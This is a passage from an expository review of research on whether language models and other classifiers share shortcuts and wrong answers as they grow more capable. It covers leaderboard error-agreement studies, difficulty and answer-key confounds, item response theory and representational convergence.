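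Replacement is harder to rule out, because researchers can only test for shortcuts they have thought of. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing a known shortcut can lead a model to an unknown one. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) tested question-answering models for five known shortcuts, such as a preference for answers of a certain length. One model scored 89% on its original benchmark but 36–62% on five other datasets. Its accuracy fell by at most 11% (a conservative estimate) on questions where a known shortcut didn't work. Unknown shortcuts or harder questions could explain the rest of the drop.

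A benchmark may also fail to reveal a shortcut. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On unseen test questions, it outscored the leading image-capable models and beat radiologists by more than 10 points on average. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model can read an X-ray, and a new model could rely on textual cues where an older one used visual cues, without any visible change in results.

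If capable models mostly keep their shortcuts and add better cues, each uses more cues than its predecessors. They can still fail together, because models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same shortcuts. These failures would occur mostly on unusual inputs, where the better cue is weak and the shortcuts lead to the same wrong answer. An ordinary test set contains few such inputs, just as only one in 400 UrbanCars training pictures has both the wrong background and the wrong object.

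## Shared wrong answers among language models

Language models from different developers often give the same wrong answer to the same question. In two large comparisons from 2025, more accurate models shared wrong answers more often. Both comparisons used public leaderboards that publish every model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

### The capability trend

Goel and colleagues took the answers of 130 models from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. The models ranged from ones with well under a billion parameters to large ones such as Llama 3.3 70B. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 academic subjects and usually offers ten options per question, and from 23 reasoning tasks in Big-Bench Hard.

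The researchers sorted the models by accuracy into five bands of about equal size. For each model, they averaged its κp with the models in the same band that came from other developers, then plotted this average against the model's accuracy. The average rose with accuracy on both benchmarks overall, within each of the 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, and within most of the Big-Bench Hard tasks. The estimates for those tasks are noisier because each task has at most 250 questions.

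The bands keep the accuracies in each comparison close together, because a large gap in accuracy would limit κp regardless of the models' strategies. The developer rule excludes pairs such as Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, where one model may have been built from the other or trained on its outputs. Without this rule, the trend could appear just because the strongest models belonged to more such pairs on the leaderboard.

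The paper charts the trend but gives no slope. For scale, κp ranged from 0.01 to 0.17 among models from different developers with 7 to 8 billion parameters and similar accuracy. These models agreed more than chance predicts but were far from interchangeable.

Some of the rise at the bottom of the range is unavoidable. A model that gives all ten options the same probability has a κp of exactly 0 with every other model, because it has no preferences for another model to share. The smallest models on the list were probably close to guessing on MMLU-Pro. Models' mistakes can coincide only once they move away from guessing and start to favour particular wrong answers. A rise among models that are already well above guessing is therefore better evidence of convergence.

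The trend also appeared with ordinary error consistency and with a version of κp that ignores probabilities. But there was no clear trend with Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the models' full probability distributions and does not correct for accuracy.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time on average, against 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with four options per question, agreement was 60%, against 33% by chance. Agreement exceeded chance for every pair on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second.

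A few pairs of models gave almost identical wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models are related, but independent models would be very unlikely to agree this often. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, but this rule cannot exclude undisclosed relationships of this kind.

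Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to find out which pairs of models agree most. A regression estimates how much each feature of a pair adds to its agreement when the other features stay the same. The table gives the main results in percentage points of both-wrong agreement. Accuracy is in standard deviations from the average model, so a model with a value of 1 is more accurate than roughly five-sixths of the others if accuracies follow a bell curve.

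| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: average accuracy, different companies and architectures | 39.8 | 60.2 |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| First model's accuracy, per standard deviation | +1.4 | +5.5 |
| Second model's accuracy, per standard deviation | +1.3 | +5.4 |
| Product of the two accuracies | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The last row is an interaction, so its effect depends on both models' accuracies together. If both HELM models are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, the predicted agreement is 60.2 + 5.5 + 5.4 + 2.6 = 73.7%. If both are one standard deviation below, the individual terms turn negative but their product stays positive, so the predicted agreement is 60.2 − 5.5 − 5.4 + 2.6 = 51.9%. If one is above and the other below, it is about 58%.

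The same calculation for Hugging Face gives 44.8% for two strong models, 39.4% for two weak ones and about 38% for a mixed pair. Going from a weak pair to a strong pair adds 22 points on HELM but only about 5 on Hugging Face, where coming from the same company adds more. Because the product term is positive, models of similar accuracy also agree more, whether they are strong or weak.

The effect may be smaller partly because the Hugging Face models differed less in accuracy. Kim and colleagues chose them from the 500 most accurate of about 2,000, and most scored between 35% and 60%, while the HELM models ranged from 29% to over 80%. The Hugging Face selection also left out models that were guessing, so the trend among the Hugging Face models doesn't depend on them.

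In another regression, Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one of them was wrong. On HELM, this rate still rose with accuracy. On Hugging Face, the individual accuracy terms fell to almost zero, so two strong models had about the same predicted rate as two weak ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the trend, because accurate models with independent errors rarely fail together. The rate expected by chance therefore falls as accuracy rises, which puts a constant rate further above chance for stronger models.

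The Hugging Face result may also partly reflect shared ancestry. Many of the more accurate models there are fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, uploaded by different people, and the regression counts them as coming from different companies. Its architecture label captures some of the relationship, but only roughly, because it also groups Meta's Llama models with models of the same design that other companies trained independently.

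The published margins of error are probably too small as well. The regression treats all 60,726 pairs of Hugging Face models as independent observations, but each model appears in 348 pairs, so one unusual model affects all 348.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, on a scale from 1 to 10. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating, then correlated these differences between pairs of models. The baseline correlation was 0.65, and it was higher for models whose ratings followed the human ones more closely. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. But this method subtracts the same human rating from both models' ratings, so if the person was too generous to an applicant, both models appear to make the same error, which inflates the correlation by an unknown amount.

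### Do three models make the same forecasting errors?

Language models can also make similar errors when they forecast events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error on a question was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs, an average of 0.77. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, but the average was still 0.78 without the 154 questions that all three answered correctly with near certainty.

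Spiro concludes that the models behave like a single forecaster with some noise, and contrasts the correlation between them with the 0.1 to 0.3 that is typical between people. That range comes from a 2014 paper, and Spiro didn't measure it on the Metaculus questions.

More importantly, a high correlation is partly built into the calculation. If the outcome is yes, no forecast can be too high, and if it is no, none can be too low. Any two forecasters therefore err in the same direction on every question. Suppose two forecasters ignore the questions and each pick a random number between 0 and 1. If half of the outcomes are yes, the outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 1/12. The correlation between their errors is then:

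(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

This figure comes from two forecasters with nothing in common, yet it is almost the same as the one Spiro found. The models were much more accurate than random numbers, so their baseline would be different, but it wouldn't be zero. A fairer test would correlate the models' forecasts separately for questions whose answer turned out to be yes and those whose answer turned out to be no, and do the same with individual people's forecasts on the same questions.

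The averages are better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points. But a comparison of three models of similar age can't show whether forecasting errors converge as capability rises.

### Errors that one model repeats

A model may also make the same mistake every time it answers the same question. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They took each model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more answers with some randomness. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing as it did, and as an inconsistent error if any of them differed in meaning.

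One study tested five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion on free-text trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. Because the Qwen2.5 models belong to one family, comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of size than comparing models across a whole leaderboard.

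Asking a model the same question again does little to detect self-consistent errors. One common method flags an answer as doubtful if repeated samples differ in meaning. With Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, this method ranked an inconsistent error as more doubtful than a correct answer 88% of the time. It did so for self-consistent errors 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is evidence against larger models settling on one common set of mistakes. However, Llama, the larger model, could probably answer many of the questions correctly, and the test counted an error as shared only if Llama repeated it in every sample. Two models would also rarely give the same wrong free-text answer by chance, so even 9.6% may be well above chance.

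A second model helped detect errors because its own errors differed. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier to detect Qwen2.5-7B's errors from that model's internal activations, then added a classifier that used a second model's activations. On self-consistent errors, the chance of ranking an error as more doubtful than a correct answer rose from 82.5% to 87.9% when the second model was Llama 3.1 70B. It rose less with a small second model.

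In Ding's comparison, GPT-4.1 and the Claude models each tended to repeat their shared wrong answers when sampled again, though the sample had only 46 graduate-level science questions. The average consistency scores were about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for the Claude models.

### Newer models

Most of the models in the two leaderboard comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. The comparisons also look across different models rather than tracking one model as it improves. More accurate models tend to be newer and trained more on similar web text, so these differences, rather than accuracy itself, may explain why their errors overlap. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would have to train models on separate data and measure how much their errors overlap at several levels of accuracy.

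The 2026 finding most similar to the capability trend comes from models that judge other models' answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that leading commercial judge models were more accurate than open-weight ones (models that anyone can download) on the RewardBench benchmark, but shared more of their remaining errors. The error correlation φ averaged 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and only 0.07 between a leading judge and an open-weight one. This fits the earlier trend, but with just two groups of models, something other than capability could explain the difference.

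In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, error overlap (φ) averaged 0.38 on MMLU-Pro across 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Overlap was hardly higher between models from the same family (0.40) than between others (0.38). Errors therefore still overlap considerably among 2026 models, but Chen does not compare the overlap at different levels of accuracy in the main results.

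Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter chance level. They compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, including mathematics problems with numerical answers. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would match by chance. A tempting wrong option raises the chance level for that question. The simpler baseline of Kim and colleagues doesn't account for this.

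They then tested whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. They measured structural similarity by compressing pairs of the models' responses to unrelated open-ended prompts, since texts with similar structure take up less space when compressed together. After accounting for accuracy and similarity in meaning, pairs of models whose responses were less similar in structure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks (average partial correlation −0.22, 95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). The effect is modest, but it shows that equally capable pairs can differ in how many mistakes they share.

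More strongly correlated errors don't necessarily mean more shared errors in total. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If each model accepts a share e of false claims and their errors correlate at φ, the rate is:

e² + φ·e·(1 − e)

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation (φ) of 0.26, they will both accept the same false claim 8.2% of the time. If better models each accepted 10% of false claims and had a φ of 0.5, that figure would fall to 5.5%. Each model would share 55% of its errors with the other, up from 41%, but they would share fewer errors in total because each would make fewer.

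Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models by training simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, the correlation (φ) between two models averaged 0.36 if they came from the same family and 0.26 if they came from different families. Both models accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time in same-family pairs and 8.9% of the time in different-family pairs. With another type of classifier, this rate was slightly higher for different-family pairs. The models' individual error rates affected how often both were wrong more than family did.

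### Free text and software tasks

Multiple-choice questions can hide failures that all models share. If 20 models guess among four options, there is a 0.3% chance that all of them are wrong. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions both with and without the answer options. With the options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models failed the same ten questions, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. The models didn't necessarily give the same wrong answers to those ten, though, because free-text answers can be wrong in many ways.

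When models classify text, their labels can agree with each other more than with human judgement. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled student difficulties in 100 items from mathematics tutoring dialogues. Cohen's kappa, calculated here on the labels themselves, was 0.76 to 0.78 between models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between a model and the agreed human labels. The models also agreed with each other more than the two human raters did before settling their differences.

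Shared instructions can lead models that work differently to the same wrong answer. In the debt-covenant comparison from *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, all four models agreed that certain filings contained no limit set by lenders, but about one in 20 of those filings did. All 16 missed cases in the sample came from rules given to every model, such as which part of the filing to read, so changing the models would not have corrected them.

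Models working as software agents also fail on many of the same tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested nine leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 69 programming tasks that require an agent to keep building on its own code. All nine models failed 38 of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon each solved about a quarter of the tasks at least once. If each of the nine models had solved its own random quarter, only about five tasks would have remained unsolved.

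Much of this overlap probably comes from the difficulty of the tasks. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) compared repeated attempts at the same programming problems and found that at least 71% of the variation in success came from differences between problems rather than between attempts at the same problem. When Qwen3.5 was run in two agent programs, its success rates on 7,102 problems had a rank correlation of 0.67 between the programs, even though one solved 47% on average and the other 33%.

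The best agent on a benchmark can fail on many tasks that other agents solve. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) collected 166 test runs from October 2023 to September 2026 on a benchmark of 500 software issues. The best run solved 79% of the issues and failed on about 104. Only 27 issues went unsolved in every run, so about three-quarters of the issues that the best run missed were each solved by at least one other run. The results record only whether each run solved an issue, so they don't show whether two agents that failed on the same issue made the same mistake in their code.

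## How much of the overlap comes from hard questions and wrong answer keys

The chance levels behind κ, CAPA and the both-wrong agreement rate assume that all questions are equally hard and all official answers are correct. Hard questions and wrong answer keys can therefore make models with different strategies look alike. Allowing for difficulty removes much of the apparent dependence between language models, but researchers estimate difficulty from the models' own failures, so the correction may also remove real dependence. Wrong answer keys distort the results of accurate models most, and could explain part of why shared errors increase with capability.

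### How difficulty alone raises κ

Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard. Two models each get 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, and their errors are independent within each half. Both have 60% accuracy, so the usual formula predicts that they will agree on 52% of the questions. But they agree on 82% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones, or 70% overall, which gives a κ of 0.38 even though κ is 0 within each half.

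Difficulty can also produce a trend. The table shows three pairs of models on the same test, all with independent errors within each half.

| Right on easy half | Right on hard half | Overall accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 30% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 30% | 60% | 0.38 |
| 98% | 72% | 85% | 0.13 |

κ doubles as accuracy rises from 30% to 60%, which is close to the range of most models on the Hugging Face leaderboard. It then falls, because the strongest pair gets most of the hard questions right too. So difficulty doesn't have to make κ rise with capability, but over some ranges it will.

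In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise this objection to the comparisons by Goel and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. (Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the Kim study.) "Monoculture" is the common name for models agreeing too much. Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue that "too much" has no meaning until someone chooses a null model, which is a set of assumptions about how independent models behave that determines how much agreement to expect.

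### Adding difficulty to the null model

Psychologists developed item response theory to analyse people's exam results. Its standard two-parameter form gives the probability that model j answers question i correctly:

P(right) = σ(aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ))

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty, and aᵢ is its discrimination, or how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. With the logistic version of σ and a discrimination of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance and a model one unit below has a 27% chance. With a discrimination of 3, the chances are 95% and 5%. The theory assumes that models' answers are independent once we know the models' abilities and the properties of the questions.

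Jo and colleagues fitted an equivalent formula to 72 models on the HELM leaderboard and 451 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. They then subtracted each predicted probability from the result, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If the formula predicted an 80% chance that a model would be right and it was wrong, the remainder is −0.8. Their measure of excess agreement is the correlation between two models' remainders. To capture agreement on particular wrong answers, they treated every answer option as a separate item, so the 14,042 four-option questions on HELM became 56,168 items.

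Giving all items the same difficulty made the AI models appear strongly correlated, as they had with the null models of the two earlier studies. Letting difficulty vary shrank the correlations substantially on both leaderboards, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Scoring whole questions instead of separate options made little difference.

Part of this fall follows from the method. Fitting a separate difficulty to each item makes the models' remainders on that item roughly cancel out, so if some models do better than predicted, others must do worse. The average correlation over all pairs must therefore be near zero or slightly negative, however alike the models are. The method can still detect a group of models that resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, but not an overlap that all the models share equally.

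The experiment also doesn't test the capability trend directly. It shows that dependence in general shrinks once the null model includes difficulty, but it doesn't compare how much remains in pairs of weak models with how much remains in pairs of strong models.

### Hard for which models?

A hundred classifiers that detect cows by looking for grass would all miss cows on beaches. If we estimated difficulty from them alone, beach photographs would count as very hard, and the classifiers would seem independent. Adding classifiers that use outlines would show that many beach photographs are easy, so difficulty would no longer explain the grass classifiers' shared failures on them.

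Jo and colleagues produced this effect with real models. They trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which share the method of combining many decision trees. Analysed alone, the forests showed no clear correlation, because the fit accounted for their agreement by rating many cases as very easy or very hard. As the researchers added logistic regressions, neural networks and finally 25 artificial models with random errors, the estimated difficulties became less extreme and the forests appeared increasingly correlated. On HELM, OpenAI's models likewise seemed independent when analysed alone, but correlated once the analysis included other companies' models.

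The choice of models can therefore raise or lower the measured dependence. A uniform population hides dependence, but an analyst could make any group look dependent by adding enough models that fail at random.

A larger sample doesn't remove the problem. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, estimated the difficulty of the same 14,042 questions from 1,000 open-weight models. Estimates from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.992. The estimates are very precise, but both halves come from the same population and will share its systematic errors. The 1,000 models included only 869 distinct ones, built from 50 combinations of model family and size.

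Estimating difficulty without using model results would avoid this circularity, but it is hard to do from the questions alone. Paquin and Jain used a language encoder to predict difficulty from the text of each question and its options, and their predictions explained only about 13% of the variation.

### A null model can explain any agreement

A null model might include factors other than difficulty. Some models may be better at mathematics and others at law, which would also make their errors overlap. Allowing for more such factors always leaves less agreement to explain, and there is no natural point at which to stop. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of agreement among m models, some null model reproduces it exactly while treating the models as independent.

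The proof assigns each question a hidden type, defined as the list of models that answer it correctly. With m models, there are at most 2ᵐ types. Once we know a question's type, we know every model's result, so learning one model's result adds no information about another's. The results are therefore independent given the type. Even two identical copies of a model meet this condition, because they are both right on every question of one type and both wrong on every question of the other.

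Nobody would use that null model, but less extreme versions have a similar effect. When Jo and colleagues represented each AI model by up to 64 abilities instead of one, the remaining correlations on both leaderboards moved towards zero. They conclude that researchers should choose the null model from theory about how models behave, decide in advance what kinds of agreement it may explain away, and check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

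Jo and colleagues tried this on their own data by giving each model two abilities. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that matched neither overall accuracy nor strength in particular subjects. The clusters seemed to follow the models' developers and families. A null model that includes this factor would explain away the dependence that researchers want to detect, so they conclude that some real dependence exists on that leaderboard. On HELM, the two abilities reduced to one, which closely tracked accuracy. The HELM models may be independent apart from difficulty, or they may be too similar for the data to show how they depend on each other.

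Despite the theorem, some null models are better than others for studying decision strategies. Item response theory treats both a photograph too dark to show the cow and models' shared reliance on grass as difficulty, but only the reliance on grass is a decision strategy. More data from the same models won't separate the two, but changing one cue at a time can, as in the experiments on shape and texture.

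### Tests that control for difficulty

Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder of their trend. This counts against the idea that a few very hard questions produce the trend. But the objection is that mixing easy and hard questions can itself raise κ. In the two-part test above, κ is 0 for the easy half, 0 for the hard half and 0.38 for the whole. Similar values for easy and hard questions therefore don't answer the objection unless they also stay well above zero within groups of equally hard questions.

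In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed two tests that account for question difficulty and partly avoid the circularity. They gave 18 models from six families 1,000 biology and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro. For each pair of models, they estimated question difficulty from the other 16 models.

The test for joint failures has five steps:

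1. Take the share of the other 16 models that fail a question as its difficulty, d.
2. For each of the two models, estimate how its probability of failure depends on d. Call the two probabilities for this question p₁ and p₂.
3. Score the question 1 if both models fail it and 0 otherwise, then subtract p₁·p₂, the probability of a joint failure if the models are independent at that difficulty.
4. Multiply the result by 1 − d, so that easy questions count more, and average over all questions.
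5. Simulate many pairs of independent models with the same probabilities, to see how often chance alone gives an average this high.

The weighting makes a joint failure count much more on an easy question than on a hard one. Suppose two of the other 16 models fail a question, so d is 0.125, and each model in the pair has a 15% chance of failing it. If both models in the pair fail, the question adds 0.86 to the total. If instead 14 of the 16 fail and each model in the pair has an 85% chance of failing, a joint failure adds only 0.03. Kuai and colleagues argue that a joint failure on an easy question is better evidence of a shared blind spot.

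Their test for shared wrong options uses only the questions that both models fail. Like Tieman and Markou, the researchers allow for some wrong options being more tempting than others. They estimate the popularity of each wrong option k, written πₖ, from the other models that got the question wrong. Two independent models would choose the same wrong option with probability c = Σπₖ². The test compares this probability with whether the pair did choose the same option, and it weights each question by −log c so that unlikely matches count more.

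Both tests found pairs with significant dependence, even after correcting for the number of pairs tested. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B scored highest on both, as expected for two versions of one model. But models from different companies also showed dependence. Llama 2 70B and Qwen1.5 110B had the second-highest excess of joint failures. On shared wrong options, the highest-scoring pairs included Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, DeepSeek V2.5 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet with GPT-5.

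These results are good evidence that difficulty doesn't explain all the overlap, at least for some pairs. The other 16 models may share blind spots with the pair, and the tests understate dependence in that respect because they count any failure common to all 18 as difficulty.

The test for shared options may overstate the overlap in another respect. To avoid giving any option a popularity of zero, Kuai and colleagues add one imaginary vote to each wrong option. Suppose a question has nine wrong options, and six of the other models fail it and all choose C. With the added votes, C's popularity is 7/15, and the expected match rate is only 25%, although every model that failed chose the same option. If the two models being compared also choose C, the test underestimates how likely that match was. The distortion is largest on questions that few other models fail.

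Neither test shows that dependence grows with capability. The ten pairs with the largest excess of joint failures all come from the Llama and Qwen1.5 families, which were far from the strongest models compared. But weaker models fail more often, so this index can rise higher for them. The match between Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5 fits the capability trend better, but it has another possible explanation.

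### How wrong answer keys create a trend

If a question's official answer is wrong, every model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong, and these models all appear to make the same error. As models become more accurate, such questions account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

Suppose 60 of 1,000 four-option questions have a wrong key, and every answer to them counts as wrong. Suppose also that the models' real errors are independent and spread at random among the wrong options. The table gives the results for pairs of equally accurate models.

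| True accuracy | Official accuracy | Questions marked wrong for both | κ | Same answer when both are marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.4% | 210 | 0.08 | 36% |
| 80% | 75.2% | 98 | 0.19 | 53% |
| 95% | 89.3% | 62 | 0.53 | 88% |

The 60% pair has 150 real joint errors among its 210, so the faulty questions hardly matter. The 95% pair has only about two, and the other 60 come from the key. Both measures rise steeply with accuracy, although no pair shares a strategy. In general, if a share m of the questions has a wrong key and both models have true accuracy a, then:

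κ = m·a / (1 − (1 − m)·a)

With the same 6% of keys wrong, two models with 99% true accuracy would have a κ of 0.86. Even if only 1% of the keys were wrong, two models with 95% true accuracy would have a κ of 0.16.

An error rate of 6% is realistic, since HELM's questions come from MMLU, and Paquin and Jain cite an estimate by Gema and colleagues (2025) that 6.49% of MMLU's labels contain errors. If 6% of HELM's questions had a wrong key, this alone would produce a κ of 0.03 for a pair of models with 29% official accuracy and 0.26 for a pair with 80%. When both models were marked wrong, the first pair would agree 33% of the time and the second 63%. In the regression by Kim and colleagues, that rate was about 52% for weaker pairs and 74% for stronger ones. Wrong keys therefore can't explain why weak models agree so often, but they might explain a good part of the increase from weaker to stronger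 pairs.

These figures are a worst case, because some faulty questions are only ambiguous and models may still choose the official answer. The effect on the trend that Goel and colleagues found is probably smaller. The same share of wrong keys would raise κ only from 0.03 to 0.10 between 35% and 60% accuracy, the range of most Hugging Face models. The problem is most serious when comparing the newest models on benchmarks they have almost solved.

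Errors in the answer key could also produce the match between Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5. On a question with a wrong key, both might give the true answer while the weaker models spread across several options. The tests by Kuai and colleagues treat the official answers as correct, so they would count this agreement as an unlikely shared mistake.

### Finding and removing the faulty questions

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, search for wrong keys by looking for questions that stronger models get "wrong" more often. They add a floor c and a ceiling d to the formula:

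P(matches the key) = c + (d − c)·σ(a(θ − b))

The ceiling, d, is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model gives the official answer. The method fits the formula to each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, models match the answer key less often as their ability rises, and the method flags the question.

Using 114 models and seven benchmarks, the method flagged 874 of 19,164 items (4.6%). GPT-5.4, given other models' arguments for and against each key, classified 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the unflagged items as having a wrong key or no single best answer. Together, these rates suggest that between 6% and 7% of all the items were faulty. The share flagged ranged from under 1% on multiple-choice versions of two mathematics benchmarks to 32% on one set of paired chat responses.

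Land and Bikel also found that new benchmarks often contain errors copied from older ones, including wrong answer keys from MMLU-Pro. A trend that appears on two benchmarks may therefore come from the same faulty questions.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured the error that 15 open-weight models shared on 529 Fermi problems, which call for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They then removed the problems whose official answers might be wrong and measured again. They flagged a problem if the middle half of the models' estimates lay within a factor of ten of each other but the estimates missed the official answer by a factor of about 30 or more. Removing the 29 flagged problems (5.5%) reduced the typical shared error from 1.414 to 1.339 orders of magnitude, a drop of 5.3%. They conclude that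 wrong keys are not the main source of the shared error.

That conclusion is sound for these models, but it doesn't carry over to stronger ones. A single model came within half an order of magnitude of the official answer on only 12–34% of the problems. Models this weak make so many real errors that a few wrong answer keys can have little effect, as in the first row of the table above.

With strong models, deleting flagged questions also risks removing some of the best evidence for convergence, because their answers look the same whether they share a mistake or the key is wrong. Land and Bikel acknowledge that you can't tell from a model's responses which case applies. Their method flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test for which two independent experts had to confirm each answer. Land and Bikel treated all six keys as correct. Weaker models had answered these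 questions almost at random, while stronger ones had settled on the same plausible wrong option on each.

Another strong model can't reliably check the answer key, because it may make the same mistakes as the models being tested. The ranking of suspicious items barely changed when Land and Bikel left GPT-5.4's own answers out of the data, but that doesn't rule out errors GPT-5.4 shares with the other models. An outside source, when one exists, can settle whether the key is right. Of the 29 problems Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged, four had a value they could check independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were too poorly defined to have a single right answer.

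## Whether internal representations converge

Researchers can also compare two models' internal representations, which are what the models compute between input and output. This comparison requires no answer key. By some measures, the representations become more alike as models become more capable. The increase is clearest when researchers measure which inputs the models treat as related, and much weaker when they measure how far apart the models place inputs. Even models with very similar representations can use different decision strategies.

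### Comparing two representations

A representation assigns each input a list of numbers, usually the outputs of the units in one layer. The list can be treated as a position in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. To compare two models, researchers look at relations between inputs, such as which photographs lie closest to a photograph of a cow. They can't compare the numbers one by one, because the two models' lists may differ in length, or one model's arrangement of the inputs may be a rotated version of the other's.

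The mutual nearest-neighbour score finds the k closest inputs to each input in both models and counts how many are the same:

score = average over all inputs of (neighbours that both models share / k)

The table shows an example with five photographs, two neighbours each (k = 2), and representations that consist of a single number.

| Photograph | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest in A | Nearest in B | Shared |
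|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0 | 0 | sheep, horse | sheep, horse | 2 |
| Sheep | 1 | 1 | cow, horse | cow, horse | 2 |
| Horse | 3 | 3 | sheep, cow | tractor, sheep | 1 |
| Tractor | 10 | 4.5 | lorry, horse | horse, sheep | 1 |
| Lorry | 12 | 10 | tractor, horse | tractor, horse | 2 |

The models share 8 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.8. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, where k is the number of neighbours compared for each input and n is the number of inputs. That average is 0.5 here, but about 0.01 with ten neighbours per input and 1,024 inputs.

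This score ignores distances. The lorry has the same neighbours in both models, although the tractor is 2 units from it in one and 5.5 in the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), another common measure, compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, including unrelated ones.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data, objectives and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text). The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, with training data as the shadows on the wall. They give three reasons to expect convergence:

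- **More tasks leave fewer workable representations.** Each new task or training example is another constraint, and fewer representations satisfy all of them.
- **Larger models can reach the shared optimum.** If one representation is best, two small models may both be unable to express it and settle on different approximations. Larger models can get closer to it, and so to each other.
- **Training favours simple solutions.** A large model could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple fits. Huh and colleagues argue that this tendency grows with size.

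The first two arguments depend on the third because, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, models that compute the same outputs can still have different representations. Braun and colleagues found that this remains true in small linear networks even when the networks have low error on new data or are robust to noisy inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does narrow the range of possible representations, and they suggest that training methods that favour small weights could have a similar effect. But a simple solution isn't necessarily an accurate picture of reality. Shah and colleagues trained networks that ignored perfectly predictive cues and relied on a simpler, less accurate one.

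Huh and colleagues also work out what the shared representation might be in an idealised world. They consider contrastive learners, which learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. The best representation for such a learner makes the similarity of observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = ln[P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))]

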